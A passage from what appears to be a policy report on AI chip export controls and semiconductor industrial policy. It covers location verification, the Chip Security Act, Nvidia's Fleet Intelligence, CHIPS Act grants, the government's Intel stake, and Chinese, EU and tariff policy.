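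A narrower control would require knowing where a chip is, who uses it and, in some proposals, for what purpose. A signal can test a chip's location. Identifying the user depends on records, which a customer can falsify, and only someone monitoring the computer while it runs can see what it is used for. This matters particularly for China, because knowing that a chip is in Shanghai does not help BIS decide whether its use there is harmless.

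### Approved buyers

The oldest method is to vet a buyer once and then let it receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS created its validated end-user programme for this purpose in June 2007, in the same rule that restricted exports for China's military, and opened it to foreign data centres in 2024. For large buyers this costs little per chip, but the approval reflects only what officials knew when they granted it.

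Nvidia's certification of cloud providers illustrates the weakness. McGuire cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the largest smuggling case, became a certified Nvidia provider in November 2023. This was three weeks after BIS tightened its controls on Chinese-headquartered buyers and four days after Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company. According to The Business Times, a federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert technology to China, which the company denies. The certification was commercial, not a government licence, but officials who relied on the place of registration would have made the same mistake.

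McGuire also describes a gap inside the United States. The controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms on American soil, so companies could sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

The rule of November 2026 contains a simpler approval scheme. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does not apply to qualifying buyers with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the sale. This exemption is easy to administer, but it gives Amazon an advantage over a Malaysian cloud company that may be just as careful. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, of the American server company International Computer Concepts, as saying that Malaysian customers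 who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported more safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### Checks on cloud customers

Banks have to establish who their customers are and who owns them. A similar duty for cloud providers would make them verify a large customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari considers this a near-term option because it needs administrative work but no new technology. The 2023 US executive order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules. That makes the order a weak precedent, though Ansari treats it as a working one.

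Providers would not have to read anyone's code. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for them. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approaches a regulatory threshold. For example, the revoked order required a report on any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs might achieve 40 percent of that:

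10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Very few customers rent that much, so a provider could check them thoroughly and leave the rest alone. But a customer can divide its work among several providers or countries, so no single one sees the total.

The November rule on remote access sets a far lower threshold of about 758 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete the same training run. The rule regulates the delivery of chips to the data centre, not the rental itself, so suppliers have to question data centres, which have to trace their customers' ultimate parent companies. A shell company can get past this check, as it can get past buyer approval.

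Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly. Nvidia now supports writing the new rules into statute. BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a main topic.

### Can a provider tell what the chips are doing?

The remote-access rule applies to customers based almost entirely on where they are headquartered. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, apparently the systems that choose which products or videos to show a user. Such an exception makes the control more precise, but someone has to verify that the chips are actually used for recommendations.

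Software can partly do this from outside, because training a model produces a characteristic pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training runs, and the software misses 5 percent of those runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs. It would find 95 training runs but also flag 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works against customers who try to disguise their jobs. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could only identify training, and couldn't tell whether the model being trained was dangerous.

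Power consumption alone is a cruder signal. It can reveal a large computing site, but climate simulations and financial models also draw steady power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often someone monitoring power would mistake such work for AI training.

### A chip registry and timed signals

A registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, much as governments register cars. Sastry and colleagues include an international version among their proposals. Manufacturers and large buyers already hold much of the information, but no government has a complete record. With a registry, a company would find it harder to lose 1,000 chips unnoticed, and inspectors would know where to look. But the registry would rely on people to file accurate entries, and it would miss chips sold before it began unless their owners came forward.

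Timed signals provide a way to test the entry for location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A reply that reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 13 milliseconds therefore cannot have come from a chip there:

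2 × 2,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 13.3 milliseconds.

The test is better at confirming that a chip is in a permitted place than at proving that it has been moved elsewhere. A congested or indirect connection makes a chip in a permitted place look farther away than it is, and a chip that is switched off, broken or deliberately kept offline does not reply at all. Near a border, the test needs a nearby server and a fast connection. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a useful reply there would have to arrive in about a millisecond. Tampering is also possible, especially for a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Ansari argues for a standard like that of nuclear inspections, in which tampering leaves evidence, because nobody can make a chip that resists every attack.

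Whether chip tracking works at scale is less disputed than it was. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said Nvidia's technical representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

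### What Nvidia announced on 30 November

About two weeks later Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and provides it free. It also helps customers monitor their chips' health, which gives them some reason to install it. The software is available as an open-source project, so suspicious buyers can inspect at least part of it.

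Nvidia also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the remote-access rule worldwide. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and set up a national security team under a new vice president. These appointments may improve the vetting of buyers, but Nvidia still profits from the sales its staff would have to refuse.

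Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to less than 2 percent of Nvidia's estimated 2026 shipments. This is good evidence that the software works for willing customers, but there is little evidence of how it would work with unwilling ones. The tool also doesn't verify who uses the chips. If a neocloud in Malaysia kept every chip in its registered building and rented them all to one Chinese company, the chips would still pass the location check.

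### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks on exported AI chips. The first version, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A House committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the act is now in the House's final defence bill.

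The version of the act that Huizenga (2026) offered the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is more flexible than earlier ones because it lets the department choose among methods, although the wording may have changed again since. An exporter might satisfy the requirement through regular inspections of the buyer's site or through timed signals. A company that is headquartered in America, or that the department considers reliable, could instead certify periodically that it still has all its chips. The department could also accept any other method that gives "significant confidence", and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

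Under this text, the department has 210 days after enactment to report on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. The rules may require companies to report any chip whose location they cannot confirm, once they have had a reasonable time to repair the fault. The department may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, in effect an American registry. Two years after enactment, it must begin annual reviews of whether to require stronger methods. It can waive the requirements if they harm American competitiveness and security, but it must first send Congress a quantitative justification.

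The flexibility makes the act cheaper to comply with and possibly easier to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version because a single method is enough to comply and because "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator who knows the date can prepare. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The June text keeps the word "periodic". It also excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not close the gap McGuire describes for sales to companies like Aivres.

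The direct public cost would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write rules and process reports but could hardly inspect data centres around the world, so companies would do much of the checking. The office also expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information, but that figure covers only companies that do not need an export licence. US budget law does not count licence conditions as a mandate, so the estimate leaves out the cost of meeting them, which may be the largest private cost.

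### Controls inside the chip

The June text would not direct the department to require physical changes to chips or to require features that hinder their operation, such as a remote off switch. Two older proposals would need both. One would limit how many chips can work together. A manufacturer could give each chip fast connections to a fixed group of, say, 64 others and only slow connections beyond it. Each group could run models for customers, but training a frontier model across many groups would be slow. Nobody would have to monitor the chips after the sale.

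The H800's slower links, a weaker form of this limit, did not stop DeepSeek from training its V3 model. A stricter limit would hinder training more, but it would also hurt harmless users, because the largest models need many connected chips just to answer customers. Methods for training across distant sites are improving, which makes the limit less effective, and a government that set the limit wrongly could not change it on chips already exported.

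A licence stored on the chip would be easier to adjust. The chip would count its operations against an allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. Regulators could renew licences for approved users and refuse them to others. They could not tell a medical model from a weapons programme by a plain count of operations, so they would need other evidence of use.

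Ansari compares three designs. Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the processor, each able to switch off essential circuits. With 10,000 blocks of at most 40,000 transistors, they would take up little of an H100, which has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent.

Another design puts a guard processor and the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but everything entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guard, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. The cheapest design would reuse the performance counters that H100s already contain. Engineers built those counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner.

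No working prototype of a governance-grade meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the controls would therefore become useful between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, buyers may have good alternatives from manufacturers that do not install the controls.

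### Does precision reduce the distortion?

An invented example shows when a targeted check beats a ban. Suppose foreign companies place 1,000 orders for chips. 980 orders are harmless, and each yields a gain of $1 million. The other 20 each cause $100 million of damage, and the government ignores what those buyers gain. A check costs $100,000 per order and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the harmless orders.

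| Policy | Harmless orders allowed | Harmful orders allowed | Cost of checks ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 980 | 20 | 0 | −1,020 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check that catches 18 harmful orders | 931 | 2 | 100 | 631 |
| Check that catches 10 harmful orders | 931 | 10 | 100 | −169 |

With these numbers, the check has to catch at least 12 of the 20 harmful orders to do better than the ban. If each harmful order did $1 billion of damage, missing even one would outweigh the benefit of all the permitted trade. Precise controls therefore suit risks that need many chips, such as a large training run, because a few missed shipments do little damage, but they are a poor fit for military research if it needs only a few hundred chips.

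The comparison also depends on what the check replaces, because a precise check reduces distortion only when it lets a government remove a broader restriction. In a country where all 1,000 orders are harmless, free trade yields $1 billion. Adding the same check reduces this to $850 million, because it refuses 50 of the orders and costs $100 million to run.

So far, location verification has mostly tightened controls. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to increase the number of licence refusals, and Nvidia's new requirement adds to the November licence rules without replacing any of them. But the June text could also lead to wider trade, because it requires the department to report whether it could relax controls on countries whose imported chips carry security mechanisms. Malaysia and Singapore are the obvious candidates, since the official concern there is that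 chips will move on to China. A location check addresses that concern directly, and BIS could exempt any buyer who accepts one, whatever its nationality. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval.

There is no comparable bargain for China yet. Replacing the ban there would require reliable evidence about who uses the equipment and for what. That evidence would have to come from equipment controlled by a government that might want to falsify it.

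### Trust, security and control from abroad

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much information they expose. A timed signal reveals roughly where a chip is. A customer check collects names, owners and business plans. Monitoring workloads could reveal when a company is about to finish a new model. Sastry and colleagues warn that this kind of commercial and strategic information could leak, and propose developing monitoring methods that confirm compliance without disclosing the work.

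An on-chip licence creates a more serious security problem, because anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw might disable computers in hospitals and banks. Nvidia's security chief argued similarly in August 2025, calling built-in off switches a gift to hackers. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, since Chinese regulators suspected the H20 of containing remote controls, which Nvidia denied. But Nvidia also lost sales in China, which shows that suspicion alone can deter buyers.

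Buyers in friendly countries have reasons for caution too, as the order on Anthropic's models showed. A government that could refuse to renew chip licences could cut off a whole country's data centres just as suddenly, perhaps during a trade dispute that had nothing to do with AI safety. Even if Washington never used this power, a cautious buyer would pay less for a chip subject to it or look for another supplier. This lost trade would be a cost of the precise control, as it is of a ban. Dividing the power between governments could reduce that cost. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control as a way to prevent risky training runs, and a similar design could require an allied government's consent before Washington could disable a chip.

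### Safeguards

Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, so that the rules do not affect consumers and most researchers. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centres, which protects owners of gaming cards. But it sets no minimum order, so a foreign university importing eight data-centre chips would be within its scope. The remote-access rule has a fixed minimum of twelve million TPP, which is equivalent to 758 H100s but only about 333 of the newer B200s. The number of chips needed to reach it will keep falling as chips improve.

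This is why the paper also recommends periodically revisiting the list of controlled technologies. The act's annual reviews, which begin after two years, are mainly meant to find stronger mechanisms. They would be closer to the paper's recommendation if they could also raise thresholds and drop ineffective checks.

The paper proposes reserving compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance. If somebody uses AI for ordinary fraud, a court can punish the offender and compensate the victims afterwards, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous pathogen, so the case for restricting access beforehand is stronger for pathogens.

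Sastry and colleagues want substantive and procedural safeguards on every control. For a chip buyer, due process would mean being able to learn why a sale was refused, correct mistaken evidence and appeal to someone independent. These protections matter more as controls become more precise, because a false alarm then harms a particular company. The June text requires public consultation on the new rules, but it also carries over a provision of the 2018 export control act that shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. Nvidia's private checks offer even less protection. A neocloud that Fleet Intelligence wrongly flags has to persuade its supplier, which has reason to refuse because it risks penalties for trusting the wrong customer but only a lost sale for refusing an honest one.

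## What do governments get for their money in chip factories?

Governments subsidize chip factories to increase what their own country can make, whereas export controls limit what a rival can buy. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, when Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with $39 billion for factories. A new factory in Arizona doesn't prove that such a subsidy worked, because the company might have built it anyway.

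### Why a market might build too few factories

Chipmakers improve with practice, which economists call learning by doing. A new production process yields many faulty chips at first, and engineers find the causes by running it. Latecomers struggle because their lack of practice keeps their costs high, which in turn limits how much practice they get.

Learning by doing alone does not justify a subsidy, since a company can accept low profits now to get lower costs later. TSMC appears to do this. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Taiwanese factories would typically charge 9 percent more if they ignored how production now lowers their later costs. Governments have a better reason to pay if some of the knowledge spreads to other firms (an externality).

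Goldberg and colleagues measured both effects with 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers gave the prices and quantities of the silicon wafers they had ordered. The survey identified each factory only by country, so the model treats each country as one producer. It infers costs from prices and sales, and assumes that they fall with experience:

experience = 1 + own output of this technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of this technology.

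Each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 22 percent, because cost is proportional to experience raised to the power of −0.36, and 2<sup>−0.36</sup> is about 0.78.

Suppose a new producer has made 100,000 wafers with one technology and the foreign leader has made a million. Leaving other technologies aside, the newcomer's experience is equivalent to 100,000 + 0.14 × 1,000,000 = 240,000 wafers, more than half of it from abroad. If a subsidy leads the newcomer to make another 100,000 wafers, its costs fall by about 12 percent and the leader's by only 0.5 percent. Knowledge spreads mainly from leaders to followers, so a country that subsidises a follower keeps most of the cost savings.

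Late entrants charged lower prices from the start than the leaders had, which is the evidence for these spillovers. But Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out that governments subsidised the late entrants' first years. Without spillovers in the model, the estimated saving from doubling experience drops to 4.5 percent. Knowledge also does not spread automatically, since companies can refuse to share it and export controls can stop them from sharing it.

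The remaining argument is security of supply. Taiwan has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips, according to the Lowy Institute's *Chips, subsidies, security, and great power competition*. Suppose that there is a 2 percent chance each year of an interruption that would cost the United States $500 billion, and that a domestic factory would prevent a tenth of the loss. The factory is then worth $1 billion a year as insurance, even if no interruption happens. Its owner would earn some of that through high prices in a crisis, but probably not all of it.

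A domestic factory provides only partial insurance, because no country produces all the materials and machines the factory needs. Two options described in The Daily Reporter (2025) may be cheaper, a government chip stockpile and payments to companies that keep larger inventories. These would suit the ordinary chips whose shortage stopped car production after the pandemic, but AI chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

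### How a subsidy can fail

The most common danger is that governments pay for factories that companies would have built anyway. Suppose companies plan ten factories at $10 billion each and would build six of them without help. A 35 percent tax credit for all ten costs $35 billion but adds only four factories, so the public pays $8.75 billion for each additional factory, not just the $3.5 billion credit it receives.

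Officials can also choose the wrong company. The Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy* considers chips a good target because demand is growing and better chips help other industries, but acknowledges the objection that planners rarely know which firms to back. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* makes the same objection. The objection is weaker when the company pays most of the cost, because it then has a strong reason to avoid a bad project.

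Subsidies can also create too much capacity. Governments tend to act during a shortage, but the factories open years later. Memory makers suffered heavy losses from a glut in 2023, only two years before the next shortage. There is little sign of excess capacity in AI chips now, but factories started today will open in a market nobody can forecast well.

### What the CHIPS Act pays for, and on what conditions

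By July 2026, the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that 59 percent of the funding awarded by January 2025 was for the most advanced logic chips, which include AI processors, and about 20 percent was for advanced memory.

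The Act also created a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories and equipment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. The credit can be worth much more than the grant. Samsung received a grant of about $4.7 billion for Texas projects costing $37 billion. If the whole cost qualified, a 35 percent credit would add about $13 billion. Officials negotiate each grant, but any eligible project gets the credit, even if it needs no help.

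Commerce pays grants in instalments after a company proves that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a certain number of chips. Companies can miss a milestone's anticipated date without penalty, but they lose the payment if they miss a later due date. Each project also has a clawback date, after which Commerce may demand back what it has already paid. By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, and companies had met every due date that had passed, although some milestones were behind schedule. Because the programme mostly reimburses companies for finished work, President Trump's complaint in March 2025 that recipients "don't spend" their awards is a weak criticism.

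Profit sharing limits how much the government loses when it overpays. If a company's profits exceed an agreed threshold, the company returns part of the excess. Officials cannot know in advance how much help a project needs, and unexpectedly high profits suggest that it needed less than it received. Commerce negotiated profit sharing for 27 of the first 40 projects, as GAO reported in December 2025.

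Other conditions have less to do with cost. The grants bar recipients from significantly expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, which reinforces the export controls. Recipients also can't spend the money on share buybacks, but this is hard to enforce meaningfully because a grant frees up other money for buybacks. Some early awards required companies to provide childcare for workers, but Commerce has since dropped this requirement from several of them.

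The Trump administration renegotiated many of the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a grant of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4 percent by announcing more investment, without giving up any money, and Micron received another $275 million. A company can easily meet such a target by promising future spending.

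Commerce also cancelled $7.8 billion in research awards, out of the $11 billion Congress had provided for chip research. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for replacing the main programmes. If the aim is to support knowledge that spreads, these cuts were an odd choice, because a shared research centre spreads knowledge more readily than a private factory.

### What companies have built

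The clearest success is TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which now makes advanced chips, including processors for Nvidia. Intel also began producing its most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025. Other large projects are late.

| Project | First planned start of production | Later plan | Reported reasons for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona factory | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled workers |
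| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 2026 | At least a year later | Uncertainty about funding, among others |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025, then later | Slow federal awards, among others |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Late 2030 | Shortage of construction workers |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Weak demand and Intel's finances |

Some of these delays came from the programme itself. The Act became law in August 2022, but Commerce did not announce its first final award until September 2024. Subsidies also could not quickly solve the shortage of workers. If several subsidised factories compete for the same electricians and engineers, part of the subsidy goes into higher wages.

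TSMC's success in Arizona also supports the finding that knowledge from abroad matters. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. By paying TSMC to come to Arizona, the US government brought in an experienced producer without waiting for a domestic company to catch up. However, TSMC intends to keep its newest technology in Taiwan, so the United States will probably still depend on Taiwan for the best chips.

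### How much did the subsidies add?

The best estimate of the Act's effect is for jobs, and comes from *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025). Erten and colleagues compared counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries. They also compared counties with chip factories, which were to get most of the money, with counties that had only other chip facilities. Employment rose by 110 jobs per affected county in the first comparison and 180 in the second. In total, they attribute roughly 15,000 to 16,000 chip-industry jobs to the Act, and perhaps another 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries.

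The $30.7 billion awarded by January 2025 comes to about $2 million per direct job, not counting the tax credit. That would be a very high price if the aim were employment. But the study covers only the early years, before most of the money was paid or most of the factories had opened. Erten and colleagues suggest that additional investment and learning may matter more in the long run, but their estimates do not measure either.

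The jobs began to appear around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. This timing makes it harder to judge how much the subsidy added. Samsung announced its Texas factory in November 2021, nine months before the Act became law, which might suggest that it would have built the factory anyway. But it may already have expected a subsidy. GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, announced a New York factory in July 2021 but was reportedly waiting for the Act to pass before it submitted construction plans. This suggests that the subsidy mattered, although companies seeking subsidies have an incentive to appear to need them.

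When Commerce selects materials and equipment projects, it considers whether they need the incentive to be viable in the United States. GAO does not list this criterion for the large chip factories, though Commerce did study expected profits and other subsidies when it set the award amounts. The increase in the tax credit probably added the least investment per dollar, at least for factories already under construction, because it applied to equipment that came into use from 2026 onward even if the company had decided to buy it years earlier.

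### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel won the largest grant, about $7.9 billion, and roughly $3 billion more from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with secure chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay out the remaining $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million new shares. According to Intel, the government paid $20.47 per share for a 9.9 percent stake in the company. The government has no seat on the board and must vote with the directors on most matters.

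The government also released Intel from most of its obligations. It gave up its rights to share in profits and to claw back any of the $2.2 billion it had already paid. It removed the remaining milestones from Intel's six factory projects, which now count as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Since Intel says it is investing more than $100 billion in its American sites, it could meet this condition without finishing any particular factory.

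The deal was hardly voluntary. According to court documents first reported by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026, and the case moved to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate payment. The court scheduled a hearing for 10 December.

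As an investment, the stake has done well so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the value of the shares at about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is more than twice the $11.1 billion that Intel received in total. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion of the nearly $50 billion it invested in General Motors during the financial crisis, according to Fortune (2025).

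But a rising share price does not show that the policy worked. The government had already promised Intel the money without asking for shares, so much of its gain came from the other shareholders, whose share of the company shrank. If the purpose was a more secure supply of chips, the public gave up a claim on specific factories for a claim on Intel's profits. A government could make a good return on a company that builds nothing new, and a factory that loses money could still prove vital in a crisis.

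### Regulator, customer and shareholder

The Commerce Department, which negotiated the government's stake in Intel, also writes export controls, conducts the investigations behind chip tariffs and gives grants to Intel's competitors TSMC and Samsung. The Defense Department buys Intel's chips. Each of these decisions can now change the value of the stake, which is worth billions. A tariff on chips from Taiwan, for example, could send customers to Intel even if it did nothing for security.

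Giving up a board seat does not solve this problem, because the government's influence comes mainly from its other powers. Fortune reported that some analysts wondered whether the stake might lead companies to order more chips from Intel to please the president. The Commerce lawyer had told Intel to consider how the administration's support could help with customers. Less than a month after the deal, Nvidia, which needs export licences from the Commerce Department, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia had commercial reasons for the investment, and Jensen Huang said the administration had not been involved. But outsiders can no longer easily tell whether companies make such decisions for commercial or political reasons.

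The agreement also discourages Intel from selling its factories. If Intel's stake in the manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 per share. At the early November price of about $55, the government would gain almost $8 billion on roughly 220 million shares, at the other shareholders' expense. At a market price below $20, the right would be worth almost nothing. The penalty therefore depends on Intel's share price, not on how much the country needs the factories, and it would be weakest when Intel was in trouble and most tempted to sell them.

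Commerce has since taken shares in other companies. It awarded $765 million in direct funding to five companies between August 2025 and July 2026. About 70 percent of the money went to USA Rare Earth, Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements, which produce or plan to produce metals and magnets. All three awards involved equity. In December 2025 Commerce also agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking machines. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it.

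Lincicome (2026) argues in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that one costly mistake has grown into a risky portfolio. The gains in Intel's shares weaken the financial part of this criticism. Favouritism is a more serious danger, because officials who consider how much equity a company offers may pass over a better project whose owners refuse to sell a stake.

### China's funds and its pressure to buy domestic chips

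China supports its chipmakers largely through state investment funds. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) puts its third national fund, announced in 2024, at 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. Local governments provide much more, which makes the total hard to measure.

China's support does not look unusual relative to the size of its economy. Goldberg and colleagues count $42 of support per $1,000 of China's average annual GDP between 2010 and 2022, compared with $51 in South Korea. They also estimate production subsidies from how far each country's costs were below Taiwan's, after adjusting for wages, quality and technology. The gap was 6.3 percent in China, 6.6 percent in South Korea, 6.8 percent in Japan and 4.3 percent in the United States. These are rough estimates of subsidy, because better management or cheap land could explain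 part of the gaps. They are averages for 2004 to 2019, before the latest Chinese fund.

The results have been mixed. China has large manufacturers of older chips, but SMIC's best process is still well behind TSMC's. Goldberg (2024) argues that government support works only in combination with foreign knowledge, and that this is why Taiwan and South Korea succeeded where China has not. By this account, export controls reduce the return on Chinese subsidies. Some of the money was wasted. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan with local government backing, planned a factory costing more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed before producing any chips.

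China also creates demand for its chipmakers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. In December it reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Such rules cost the treasury little because the customers pay. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a developer that spends $1 billion on Huawei's Ascend 950 gets the raw computing power that about $300 million would buy from Nvidia. The other $700 million is a hidden cost of the policy, though that cost would be much smaller if the chips were used to generate text.

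In return, Huawei should get more of the practice it needs to improve, but only a little more until it has enough memory to raise its output.

### Europe's missed target

The EU Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise more than €43 billion and to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that Europe was very unlikely to reach the 20 percent target. It cited a European Commission forecast that the share would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent. The Commission controlled about 5 percent of the expected funding, and the rest depended on national governments and companies.

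Germany had promised Intel about €10 billion for two factories in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. Germany had not paid the subsidy, so it lost several years but little money. TSMC and three European partners are building a factory in Dresden with about €5 billion of German support. The Dresden factory will mostly make chips for cars and industry, so it will add little to Europe's supply of AI computing power.

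All 27 EU governments called for a revised act in September 2025, and the Commission has been planning one. The revision could start with a better target than market share. Europe can double its output and still lose share if the rest of the world grows faster, and a larger share may not make its supply safer. It would be more useful to identify the chips and materials for which Europe depends on a single foreign source and pay to reduce those dependencies.

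### Are tariffs a cheaper way to get factories?

President Trump has described tariffs as a better incentive than grants. Tariffs raise money for the government instead of costing it money, but they make chips more expensive for everyone who uses them.

Suppose an imported chip costs $100 and a domestic one costs $120 to make. Americans buy 1 million chips, and a domestic factory could supply 100,000 of them. A subsidy of $20 per domestic chip costs taxpayers $2 million and leaves the price at $100. A 20 percent tariff would also make the factory competitive, but would raise the price of every chip to $120. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) cites an estimate that a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases of computers and similar goods by 1.3 percent. If chip purchases respond the same way, they would fall to about 740,000.

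Buyers then pay an extra $14.8 million, of which $12.8 million goes to the treasury and $2 million covers the factory's higher costs. They also lose the value of the chips they no longer buy:

½ × $20 × 260,000 = $2.6 million.

The subsidy avoids this loss, although the taxes that pay for it have costs of their own.

The 25 percent duty of January 2026 does little to bring factories to the United States, because it exempts so many American buyers. The White House said at the time that broader tariffs might follow, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Under a trade agreement with Taiwan from the same month, Taiwanese companies building factories in the United States can import a certain number of chips free of these duties. Such relief turns the tariff into a penalty for not investing. It may produce factories without a grant, but it favours large manufacturers that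 can afford to build in the United States over smaller ones that cannot.

### When can subsidies and trade policy raise welfare together?

Hashimzade and Sun study a market in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. AI chips have this property to some extent, because a popular chip attracts programmers who write software for it. Buyers ignore this benefit to others, so they buy too little, and a policy that increases sales can correct this.

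In the model, two countries each have one firm, and all the customers are in the home country. Each government subsidises its own firm's research, and the home government can also tax or subsidise imports. The price of each product is:

price = *a* + *r* − (1 − *b*) × own sales − *m* × rival's sales.

Here *a* is the basic demand for the product, *r* is the improvement from research, and *b* is the strength of the network effect. In the last term, *m* measures how closely the products compete. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if each makes the other more useful.

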